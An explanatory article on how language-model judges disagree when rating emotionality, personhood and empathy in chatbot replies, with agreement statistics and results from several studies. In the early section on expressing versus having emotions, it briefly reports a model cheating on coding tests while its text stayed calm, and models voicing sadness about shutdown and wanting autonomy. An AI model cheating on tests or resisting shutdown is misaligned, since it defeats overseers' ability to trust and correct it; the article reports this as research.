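# Disagreement among language-model judges on subjective behaviour, and how to combine their ratings

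## What does it mean for a language model to judge emotionality or personhood?

A language-model judge is a language model that researchers use to rate the output of another model, called the target. The judge stands in for a human rater at much lower cost. When the task is a mathematics problem, researchers can check the judge's verdict against the right answer. But they also use judges to rate properties with no right answer to look up, such as whether a chatbot's reply flatters the user or sounds as if a person wrote it.

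Emotionality is the degree to which a reply expresses or claims feeling. Personhood covers claims to be a person or to have what people have, such as consciousness, a childhood or a family. Both are subjective, so careful raters can disagree about them, and there is no answer key. They are worth measuring because readers respond to them. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research that links human-like wording to misplaced trust in a system and emotional dependence on it. A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot talks this way has far more messages than people can read, and so has a language model judge them, or a panel of models that rate the same messages and may disagree.

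### The judging set-up

A judge receives an item, usually one message or a short conversation, and a rubric, which defines the property and the scale to apply. It returns a label or a score, often with a line of explanation. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which introduced the AnthroBench test, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) show each judge the user's message, the target model's reply and a dictionary-style definition, then ask for a short explanation and a yes or no. They define emotions as "strong feelings resulting from one's circumstances, mood, or relationships with others".

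Suppose a user returns after a week away and the target chatbot replies, "I was so happy to hear from you." One judge labels this emotional because the sentence names a feeling in the first person. Another labels it unemotional because this judge reads the sentence as a polite formula, like "pleased to meet you", and takes the rubric to require a real claim to feel something. Both labels fit the rubric's definition, which leaves open whether polite formulas count.

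A longer rubric only partly resolves the ambiguity. Ibrahim and colleagues also tell their judges to take the reply at face value and infer nothing beyond what is explicit. At face value, the sentence reports happiness, which favours a yes. But the definition requires *strong* feelings, and the judge must still decide whether "so happy" expresses a strong feeling or is just an idiom.

Real outputs raise the same problem. DeVrio and colleagues gathered 395 outputs that people had described as human-like or harmful. One, from the companion chatbot Replika, was "Thanks for creating me", which they note can be read as convention or, if sincere, as gratitude. For personhood, "I am, in fact, a person", from Google's LaMDA, is an easy case. A "we" that groups the chatbot with its user is harder. DeVrio and colleagues count it as an implicit expression of similarity to humans, but a judge with a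 narrow rubric would not count it. The paper sorts the material into 19 types of expression and declines to draw hard boundaries between the types, or between language that is human-like and language that is not.

### Expressing, claiming and having

A reply can express an emotion or claim that the system has one, and the system may or may not actually have it. "Love that show!" expresses excitement without stating that anybody feels it. "I can feel happy, sad, angry, surprised, curious" claims emotions but expresses little emotion. Both examples come from the collection of DeVrio and colleagues. A judge that sees only the text has little basis for deciding whether the system has the emotion.

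Interpretability research shows that a model's text can hide the internal activity driving its behaviour. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) reports patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. When researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model cheated more often on coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. In some cases the text stayed composed and showed no emotion. A judge that rated such a text as unemotional would be right about the text but would miss the pattern driving the behaviour. Anthropic adds that these findings do not show whether the model feels anything.

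Claims are weak evidence too, partly because training can produce them. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes how models trained further on text containing claims of consciousness went on to express sadness about shutdown and a desire for autonomy, neither of which the text explicitly contained. Models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide even to their observable behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of their own habits, such as how cautious or wordy they are, with people's ratings of the same traits in samples of the models' writing. The average correlation was 0.09.

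*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that there is no confirmed case of AI consciousness against which to calibrate behavioural signs of it. Even if a panel agreed unanimously that a message claims sentience, their agreement would not help settle whether the target is sentient.

A judge can rate what a reply expresses or what it claims, and a good rubric specifies which. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, ask the judge whether the target claims to have emotions, desires or a history of its own, and whether it demonstrates empathy or other ways of treating the user.

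### Labels, scores and comparisons

A yes/no label is the easiest rating to count, but it conveys the least information. Two judges may detect the same mild warmth in "so happy to hear from you" yet label it differently because they have different thresholds for "emotional".

A numerical score records degree. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, has a judge rate the quality of a reply with a single whole number from 0 to 100. But a 60 has no fixed meaning. One judge may score everything ten points below another, a stable habit known as severity. A judge may also give the same reply different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten scores for each reply and found that at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score.

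In a pairwise choice, the judge compares two replies and picks the one that has more of the property, sometimes with a tie allowed. This avoids an arbitrary scale but doesn't show how emotional either reply is, since the more emotional of the two may still be cold. Comparisons can also be easier to sway than scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that when replies had irrelevant features that the judge favours, about 35 per cent of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9 per cent of absolute scores. These figures come from ratings of general quality. The rates could well be different for emotionality, since a feature that is irrelevant to quality, such as an exclamation mark, may be part of what the judge is supposed to notice.

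### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same label. But judges can agree by chance, and if both label nearly every message "no", their percentage agreement will be high even if they disagree on the few messages that matter.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is a measure of chance-corrected agreement for two raters who assign categories:

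κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random while keeping its own rates of yes and no. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

Take two invented samples of 100 messages. In one, almost no message is emotional. In the other, about half are.

| | Few emotional messages | About half emotional |
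|---|---|---|
| Both judges say yes | 1 | 48 |
| Only the first says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Both say no | 94 | 47 |
| Percentage agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 93.2% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | 0.90 |

In the left-hand sample, the first judge says yes to 3 messages and the second to 4. By chance, they would both say yes with probability 0.03 × 0.04 and both say no with probability 0.97 × 0.96, so chance agreement is 0.9324. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26. In the right-hand sample, the judges say yes to 50 and 51 messages, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

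The low kappa on the left reflects real disagreement. At least one judge found emotion in 6 of the left-hand messages, and the two agreed on only 1 of those 6. On the right, they agreed on 48 of 53. But the low kappa is also sensitive to a single rating. If the second judge had also flagged one of the two messages that only the first flagged, kappa on the left would rise from 0.26 to 0.48. The same change on the right would raise it from 0.90 to 0.92.

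High agreement with a low kappa is common and is called the kappa paradox, which *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, credits to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. Two raters checked 100 edited texts, and one said yes to all of them while the other said yes to 98. They agreed 98 per cent of the time, but their kappa was 0.00 because the first rater would have matched the second just as often by saying yes without reading the texts. When Ibrahim and colleagues had people check replies for explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user, agreement was about 96 per cent, but the chance-corrected figure was only 0.10.

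Percentage agreement, then, usually overstates how well judges agree. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired chatbot answers. The best judge by kappa matched people 85 per cent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51, and the gap between the two figures was wider for the other judges. Part of the gap probably arises because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties. When labels are lopsided, it is sensible to report more than one figure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement and two chance-corrected measures for safety ratings.

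Cohen's kappa handles only two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels, with the same number of ratings on every item. It averages the share of judge pairs that agree on each item, then corrects for chance using the whole panel's label frequencies. If five judges split four to one, for example, 6 of the 10 pairs agree. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows any number of raters and missing ratings, and it can weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale a 1 against a 5 counts more than a 4 against a 5. The paradox remains under all three measures, which are each about 0.26 on the left-hand sample.

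For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between judges or noise. It has several forms, which can give different results. If one judge scores four messages 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their ordinary correlation is 1 because the second judge is always exactly one point lower. The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation, which measures whether judges give the same scores, is 0.77 because it counts that one-point difference as disagreement.

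### People as a reference

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing it with people. Several people rate each item, the researcher reduces their ratings to one "gold label", often by majority, and the judge does well if it matches this label. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compares judges with human ratings on 20 datasets and recommends checking a judge against human ratings of the task at hand before using it.

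Checking a judge against human readers is reasonable for emotionality. Whether a reply comes across as emotional depends largely on how people take it, so a judge that disagrees with almost every human reader is doing something wrong. But human ratings can't serve as an answer key, because people disagree with one another too. When Contreras had 151 people rate models' replies for traits such as caution and boldness, the intraclass correlations between raters ran from 0.18 to 0.43. A majority label drawn from ratings like these hides how much the raters disagreed.

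Carelessness explains only some of that disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which more than one rating is reasonable. A rater who thinks both yes and no are defensible for "so happy to hear from you" still has to choose one. People and models may make that choice differently, and then a judge looks inaccurate even though it interprets the message as people do. In tests on 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges selected using the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected using a method that let raters mark every answer they found reasonable.

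Close agreement between model and human ratings can also mislead. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree simply because similar biases affect both, in which case the human raters need checking too. It is safer to treat human ratings as a reference to compare judges with, and to include the variation among human raters in that comparison.

Researchers respond to a divided panel in three main ways. They can keep the majority's label, as Ibrahim and colleagues do when they mark a behaviour as present if at least two of their three judges find it. They can calibrate the ratings by adjusting for an estimate of how each judge errs. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates how severe each model is relative to human raters. Or they can report how the panel split, on the view that an even split over "so happy to hear from you" is information about the message.

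## How often do judges disagree about emotion, empathy and claims of personhood?

Model judges seem to give the same answer to most yes/no questions about human-like behaviour, largely because the answer is usually no. Agreement looks much weaker on messages where any rater sees the behaviour, and it varies a lot with the property. A claim to have had a childhood is fairly easy to recognise, while sentience and empathy are harder for both people and models. The rate of disagreement has to be inferred from other figures, because researchers usually publish how well each judge matches people and much less about how often judges differ from one another.

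### How AnthroBench collects its ratings

The most detailed evidence comes from AnthroBench, a test by Ibrahim and colleagues that covers 14 behaviours in four groups. The first group is personhood claims, which include sentience, a personal history, personal relationships and first-person pronouns. The second is expressions of internal states, which cover emotions, desires and agency. The third is claims to have a body, to move or to sense things. The fourth is ways of building a relationship with the user through empathy, validation, relatability and explicit references to friendship or romance.

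To draw out these behaviours in ordinary conversation, the researchers wrote 120 opening prompts, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They used a model to adapt each prompt to eight situations, from planning a trip to coping with burnout. The four target models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Each target had 960 five-turn conversations with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which played the user, and so produced 4,800 messages.

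Software counted the pronouns. Three judges from different developers (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo) rated every message for each of the other 13 behaviours. Each judge answered three times, and its most frequent answer became its label. That makes 561,600 ratings for one target (13 behaviours × 4,800 messages × 3 judges × 3 answers). A behaviour counted as present when at least two of the three judges labelled it present.

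The judges' prompt included examples of messages that lack the behaviour but none that show it. In pilot tests, adding positive examples had produced more false positives. The threshold for a yes therefore depends partly on the prompt, even for a single judge.

### How far people agree on the same messages

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 37 professional raters label 924 of the messages, with three raters per message. They over-sampled the rarer behaviours so that the raters would see enough of them. The table shows the raters' agreement on nine of the behaviours, then how well each judge matched the raters' majority.

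| Behaviour | Human agreement | Human alpha | GPT-4 Turbo precision | Gemini 1.5 Flash precision | Claude 3.5 Sonnet precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | 0.616 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Personal relationships | 92% | 0.488 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Emotions | 71% | 0.307 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Sentience | 69% | 0.274 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Validation | 70% | 0.265 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
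| Desires | 77% | 0.233 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Relatability | 61% | 0.201 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.111 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Explicit relationship with user | 96% | 0.101 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

People agreed most about personal history, where the question is simply whether a message mentions a childhood or a home town. Even there, alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.616. It was about half that for emotions and barely above zero for empathy.

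The published percentages give a rough idea of how many messages divided the raters. With three raters and two labels, each message gets either a unanimous answer or a two-to-one split, in which only one of the three pairs of raters agrees. If the percentages are averages over pairs, the raters split on about two-thirds of the messages for empathy, 47 per cent for sentience, 43 per cent for emotions and 19 per cent for personal history.

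So a panel of models that disagreed about emotion in 40 per cent of these messages would agree about as often as a panel of people. Lopsided labels help explain the low alpha for explicit references to a relationship, but they explain less of the low alpha for empathy, where raw agreement was also poor.

The human raters and the judges also had slightly different instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues told the raters that they were reading a conversation between two people. The raters were to count inferences, such as that someone who loves going on walks with their dad can walk and has a dad. The judges' prompt also asked what a message claims or implies, but then told the judges to infer nothing beyond what was explicit. A judge that followed the second instruction strictly would miss some traits that the raters had reason to mark, and would look less accurate than it was.

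### Where the three judges part

Precision is the share of a judge's "yes" labels that the human majority also gave. The table averages this with the equivalent figure for "no" labels, weighting each by how common the label is. When a behaviour is rare, the average therefore depends mostly on the "no" labels. The near-perfect scores for explicit relationships mainly show that the judges recognise messages with no explicit reference to a relationship.

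On sentience, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a precision of 0.52, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.81 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its precision was also lower on personal relationships, at 0.74 against 0.96 and 0.94. But it did as well as the others on personal history, so it wasn't poor at judging personhood in general. The definition of sentience may be partly responsible, because it covers both being conscious and being "susceptible to sensations". One judge could count a remark about enjoying the smell of coffee, while another could require a claim to be conscious. The precision figure doesn't show whether Claude identified sentience too often or too seldom.

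The three judges' scores were much closer on emotions and empathy. All three scored close to 0.80 on emotions and between 0.60 and 0.64 on empathy. Judges with similar scores can still give different labels. If two judges each match the human majority on 80 messages out of 100, they may agree with each other on all 100 or on as few as 60, depending on whether they err on the same messages. The low empathy scores are hard to attribute to the judges alone, because the human majority label often came from a two-to-one vote.

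Ibrahim and colleagues compared the judges directly on the 62,400 combinations of message and behaviour that the judges labelled. They plot raw percentage agreement without correcting for chance, although most of the labels are "no". In the plot, every pair of judges agreed at about the same rate except on empathy and validation, where Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed least. The researchers conclude from this that there is little risk of two judges systematically outvoting the third.

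The sentience scores are a reason to doubt that conclusion. The panel's majority label had a precision of 0.81, the same as Gemini's and far from Claude's, as one would expect if the other two judges regularly outvoted Claude on the contested messages. Raw agreement over a large sample could easily hide this disagreement. If sentience appeared in 3 per cent of messages and one judge caught every case while the other missed them all, the two would still agree 97 per cent of the time.

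The judges generally agreed with a human rater about as often as two human raters agreed with each other. The main exception was GPT-4 Turbo, which did worse on validation. Matching human agreement is a reasonable standard for personal history, but it provides little reassurance for empathy, because human raters often disagree about it.

A separate experiment supports the test as a whole. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people each talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show many of the behaviours and the other prompted to show few. People rated the first version 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25, so the behaviours together affect how human a chatbot seems. But the experiment compared two extreme versions and can't show which judge was right about a particular message.

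### Newer panels

The AnthroBench judges date from 2024, and later models may rate these messages differently. *Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs*, an Apple study by Kim, Bowler and Gatys, follows much of the same design with newer judges. In March and April 2026, they generated 21,000 five-turn conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o as the targets. The judges were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1. All three come from OpenAI, so the study gives no direct evidence about disagreement between judges from different developers.

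The 14 behaviours overlap with AnthroBench's but also include ways of keeping a distance from the user, such as refusing a request or correcting a user who treats the chatbot as a person. Three people labelled each of 1,077 replies, and the majority label was used. A researcher then reviewed a sample of the labels, which led to corrections in 4.15 per cent of the annotations.

All three judges matched the human labels more than 95 per cent of the time on average. Kim and colleagues rightly don't rely on this figure, because most of the matches were agreements that a behaviour was absent. They instead report F1, which ignores such agreements and combines precision with recall (the share of the cases humans identified that the judge also finds). Averaged over the behaviours, F1 was 75.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, 73.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 70.8 per cent for GPT-4.1.

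These numbers limit how often the judges can have disagreed. If two judges are each wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of yes/no labels, they disagree on fewer than 10 per cent. But when a behaviour appears in only a few per cent of replies, judges can stay under that limit and still disagree about most of the positive cases.

The judges made different mistakes. Their combined ratings reached an F1 of 80.4 per cent, higher than any single judge's, which would be impossible if they had all been wrong on the same labels.

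Personhood claims, relatability and memory were among the hardest behaviours to identify, each with an F1 of 70 per cent or lower, while refusals and admissions of limitations reached at least 90 per cent. The low score for personhood claims may be partly due to their definition, which covers a human identity, consciousness and personal history. This definition combines two kinds of claim that AnthroBench separates, and people agreed much more on one than on the other.

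Role-play makes the label even harder to apply. In one example from the Apple study, the user plays Hermione from the Harry Potter books, and GPT-4.1-mini answers in character with a memory of an adventure they shared. Kim and colleagues tag the reply as a claim of internal states, a claim of personhood and a use of memory. A stricter reader could say that the character is making these claims and the chatbot is only telling a story, and the definition doesn't settle which reading is right. Claims about the self were most common in role-play and romantic conversations, so the doubtful cases are concentrated in the conversations with the most positives.

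However, the study's broad patterns held when Kim and colleagues repeated their main comparisons using human labels instead of the judges' labels. Empathy, for example, was still the most common behaviour. Judges that are unreliable on single replies can evidently still be used to compare large groups of replies, at least when the differences between the groups are big.

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) studied how a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has confided earlier in the conversation. It used a more varied panel of three open-weight judges from different developers (Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3 27B). The judges applied AnthroBench's definitions, giving one answer each instead of three. They also applied INTIMA, a benchmark of companionship behaviour in which judges rate each of ten behaviours, including anthropomorphism, as low, medium or high.

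On INTIMA, all three judges gave different ratings in only 1.57 per cent of cases, with one choosing low, another medium and the third high. This figure excludes two-to-one splits, even those where two judges chose low and the third chose high, so the panel's overall disagreement rate could be much higher. Pairs of judges would agree about 98 per cent of the time if all the remaining cases were unanimous, but only about 33 per cent of the time if they were all two-to-one splits.

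A low rate of three-way splits doesn't show that the judges agree more than they would by chance. Suppose three judges each rate 85 per cent of cases low, 12 per cent medium and 3 per cent high. If they assigned those ratings at random, all three would differ in 1.8 per cent of cases (6 × 0.85 × 0.12 × 0.03, where 6 is the number of ways to assign three different ratings to three judges). These percentages are invented, but mostly low ratings are plausible for behaviours such as encouraging a user to withdraw from other people.

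The figure also pools all ten behaviours, so the rate for anthropomorphism alone could be higher or lower. The AnthroBench labels have no equivalent figure, because three judges who can answer only yes or no can never all differ, so every disagreement is a two-to-one split.

### Scores for empathy and human-likeness

Much of the disagreement about empathy may arise because judges have to answer yes or no about a matter of degree. Two studies used scores instead. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested whether a chatbot keeps to the style set by its instructions. They used a single judge, DeepSeek-V3, to score 90,000 replies written in a default, sarcastic or cold style. For comparison, five people rated 36 replies on seven-point scales.

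On empathic language, the human raters had an alpha of 0.94, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.97 with their average. AnthroBench's figure was only 0.111, but the replies were very different. A third of the replies the raters saw came from a chatbot instructed to be cold and unfeeling, which makes some of the ratings easy. With each reply, the judge also received three human-rated examples, matched to the style, subject and stage of the conversation, along with the raters' reasons. A judge working from a rubric alone might do worse.

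The same raters and judge agreed much less on anthropomorphism. Reani and colleagues measured it with the Godspeed questionnaire, which asks, for instance, whether something seems machine-like or human-like. Alpha among the raters fell to 0.59, and the judge's correlation with their average fell to 0.54. The judge's average error was two points, compared with 0.4 points for empathic language. Impressions of human-likeness depend more on the individual rater than judgements of empathic language do, because raters can point to the words that make a reply empathic.

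An average error of two points is large compared with some of the effects in the study. Telling a chatbot to be cold initially lowered its anthropomorphism score by 2.5 to 2.7 points, and the score then rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points over 100 turns. Random errors average out over thousands of replies, and if the judge always scores two points too high, that error cancels when researchers compare scores. The small rise is therefore in doubt only if the judge's error changes as a conversation goes on.

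The study had only one judge, so it can't show how much judges differ. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) used four: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its dataset, MentalAlign-70k, contains 1,000 conversations in which someone seeks mental-health support, each with ten replies, one from a human and nine from models. The four judges and a group of three experts with psychiatric training scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, giving 70,000 ratings per judge. Three of the attributes concern feeling: empathy, helpfulness (relieving distress) and understanding of the user's emotional state.

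Every judge scored empathy higher on average than the experts did. The experts' average was about 4.0, and the judges' averages were higher by 0.58 points (o4-mini), 0.64 (Claude), 0.70 (Gemini) and 0.82 (GPT-4o). The judges' averages aren't exactly comparable, because the researchers left out each judge's ratings of its own replies, but they were within about 0.2 points of one another, clearly closer to each other than to the experts' average.

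The judges were better at ranking the models than at matching the experts' scores. On empathy, the consistency form of the intraclass correlation, which ignores a constant difference in scores, ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 across the four judges. The absolute-agreement form, which counts that difference, ranged from 0.29 to 0.50. So a judge could put the models in roughly the experts' order while scoring nearly all of them too high.

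The high consistency figures leave out most of the disagreement about single replies, because Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the 1,000 conversations before comparing judges with experts. The figures are also imprecise because they rest on only nine averages. For GPT-4o, the 95 per cent confidence interval for consistency on empathy ran from 0.33 to 0.89.

Their error figures, which evidently refer to individual ratings, give a better idea of how much judges and experts disagree on each reply. For empathy, the mean squared error was between 1.12 and 1.39. Subtracting the square of each judge's average inflation removes the part that comes from scoring everything too high, and leaves a typical gap of 0.85 to 0.90 points between judge and experts on a single reply. That is a large gap on a five-point scale when most scores are 4 or 5.

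On understanding, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.36, while the other three judges were between 0.79 and 0.87. Its interval was very wide, so the true gap may be smaller. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern on sentience. A judge can be about as consistent as the others on one property and much less consistent on a closely related one, so its results on empathy don't guarantee similar results on understanding, let alone personhood.

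### The figures side by side

The table below lists the main results for judges. Most values lie between 0 and 1, which makes them look more comparable than they are. A precision of 0.80 on emotions in AnthroBench and an F1 of 80 per cent in the Apple study measure different things, because the first counts correct "no" labels and the second doesn't. The correlation of 0.97 for empathic language comes from individual replies, while the intraclass correlations for empathy come from averages over 1,000 conversations. The safest comparisons are between judges within a single row. Only the INTIMA row compares judges with one another, and it counts only the most extreme kind of disagreement.

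| Property | Study and judges | Compared with | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience claims | Ibrahim and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Majority of three people | Weighted precision | 0.79, 0.81, 0.52 |
| Emotion claims | Same three judges | Majority of three people | Weighted precision | 0.80, 0.80, 0.78 |
| Empathy, yes or no | Same three judges | Majority of three people | Weighted precision | 0.63, 0.60, 0.64 |
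| Fourteen human-like behaviours | Kim and colleagues: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 | Majority of three people, with corrections | Mean F1 | 73.3%, 75.9%, 70.8% |
| Ten companionship behaviours (INTIMA) | Kwok and colleagues: Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, Gemma-3 27B | One another | Share of cases with three different ratings | 1.57% |
| Empathic language, 1 to 7 | Reani and colleagues: DeepSeek-V3 | Average of five people | Correlation | 0.97 |
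| Anthropomorphism, 1 to 7 | Same judge | Average of five people | Correlation | 0.54 |
| Empathy in mental-health replies, 1 to 5 | Badawi and colleagues: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini | Clinical experts | Intraclass correlation of model averages, consistency | 0.91, 0.84, 0.84, 0.88 |
| Same | Same four judges | Clinical experts | Intraclass correlation of model averages, absolute agreement | 0.47, 0.29, 0.38, 0.50 |

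## Why do some studies report high agreement and others low?

Published agreement figures range from near zero to above 0.9, and differences in the judges' skill explain only part of that variation. The figure also depends on how easy the property is to recognise, whether researchers compare single replies or averages, how much the replies differ, and which statistic they use. Even with the same judge and property, changing any of the last three can turn a low figure into a high one.

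### Some properties are easier to recognise

Contreras had people and judges rate five properties under a single procedure, so differences in procedure can't explain why agreement varied between properties. The 2,500 replies came from 25 models, each of which answered 20 everyday prompts five times. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies, except those from their own developer's models. The 151 human raters rated 300 of the replies. The people and judges scored the same five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

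| Property | What the statement describes | Judges with one another, single replies (correlation) | People with judges, single replies (intraclass correlation) | People with judges, model averages (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Holding back from fully engaging | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | Giving more information than the user asked for | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | Addressing the user's specific situation | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
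| Boldness | Taking an original approach | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | Deferring to the user instead of offering a judgement | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Contreras set a correlation of 0.65 in advance as the standard for agreement between judges, and responsiveness, boldness and deference all fell below it. Judges agreed less with people than with each other, and on single replies the ordinary correlation between judges' and people's scores ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

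Studies may report different levels of agreement because some behaviours are more concrete than others. A rater can usually point to the sentence where a reply sidesteps the question, but judging deference takes more interpretation. If a chatbot lists three restaurants and leaves the choice to the user, it may be deferring, or it may have offered its judgement by picking those three. Contreras suggests that the answer depends on conversational norms, which may differ between judges. AnthroBench shows a similar range, from good agreement on personal history to very little on empathy.

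But nobody measured how concrete the five properties are, and Contreras treats their order as descriptive only. Verbosity is the easiest to count, yet it comes second. The replies may also have differed more in guardedness than in the other properties. On guardedness, the judges' ordinary correlation was 0.83, but their rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme scores, was only 0.67. For deference, the two figures were almost identical. A minority of plainly guarded replies may therefore account for much of the agreement on guardedness.

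Agreement is not always lower on properties that sound vaguer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to the same task with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist. Three people checked the judge's ratings on 100 pairs of conversations. They agreed well with the judge on whether a reply reflected the role's perspective and experience, but poorly on whether it used a suitable tone and vocabulary, which sounds like the simpler property.

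One reason may be that raters answered yes/no questions instead of judging the vague property directly. A model first wrote three to seven of these questions for each task, so agreement depended on how concrete they were. The scores for tone and vocabulary were also bunched near the top. Seven of the eight models averaged between 87 and 93 out of 100, which left little variation for raters to agree about. Playing a cardiologist differs from claiming to be a person, but researchers could break personhood or emotionality into specific questions in the same way.

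### Averaging over replies

Contreras compared people's scores with judges' scores on 300 replies, about 12 per model. Reply by reply, the correlation was 0.14 for deference and 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging each model's scores before comparing them raised the correlations to 0.38 and 0.78, with the same raters and replies. A rater may misread a sentence or take a polite phrase unusually seriously in one reply, but many of these errors cancel out over 12 replies. The single-reply scores contained a lot of error, since the human raters agreed poorly with one another on them.

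Averaging can't remove an error that recurs across a model's replies. Suppose that chatbots differ in warmth, with a variance of 1 between models, and that every rater adds random error with a variance of 4 to each reply. Suppose also that two judges share a bias: both mistake length for warmth, so they overrate models that write long replies. The bias has a variance of 1 across models and is unrelated to their actual warmth. If researchers average *n* replies per model, the expected correlations are:

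person with judge = 1 / √((1 + 4/n)(2 + 4/n))

judge with judge = 2 / (2 + 4/n)

| Replies averaged per model | Person with judge | Judge with judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 1.00 |

With 100 replies per model, the two judges agree almost perfectly, but half of that agreement comes from reply length. Adding more replies, or a third judge with the same bias, won't raise their correlation with human ratings above 0.71.

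The choice of replies matters even for averages. For guardedness, the correlation of 0.78 comes from judges' scores on the same 300 replies that people read. It fell to 0.63 when Contreras used the judges' scores on all 2,500 replies. If a model happened to give unusually cautious answers among the 300, those answers affected both people's and judges' scores, which raises the first correlation.

To compare chatbots, judges only need to agree on average ratings, but to flag individual messages that claim sentience, they need to agree well on each message.

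### Looking for shared bias

Length may influence judges' ratings in real studies too, as it does in the invented example. Contreras found that judges' average verbosity scores correlated at 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, compared with 0.44 for people's scores, and takes this as evidence that judges rely too heavily on length.

But noise in the human ratings could explain much of that gap. The reliability of a model's average human verbosity score was 0.31, so even a perfect measure of what people were responding to should correlate with it at only about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 to correct for this noise gives 0.79, not far below the judges' 0.87. People may weigh length nearly as heavily as the judges do, but there were too few human ratings to show it.

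Noise is a weaker explanation for another result in the study. On responsiveness, the models' descriptions of their own habits correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Correcting for noise raises the correlation with people's ratings only to 0.26. Yet people and judges agreed reasonably well, at 0.59.

One possible explanation is that training gives language models a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. Simple features of style don't seem to be responsible, because the correlation between self-descriptions and judges' ratings rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

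The result is suggestive at best. With only 25 models, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.32 to 0.72 for the correlation with judges and from −0.21 to 0.46 for the correlation with people. The difference between the two correlations had a p-value of 0.042 in a single test, but it would not be significant after correction for the five properties studied.

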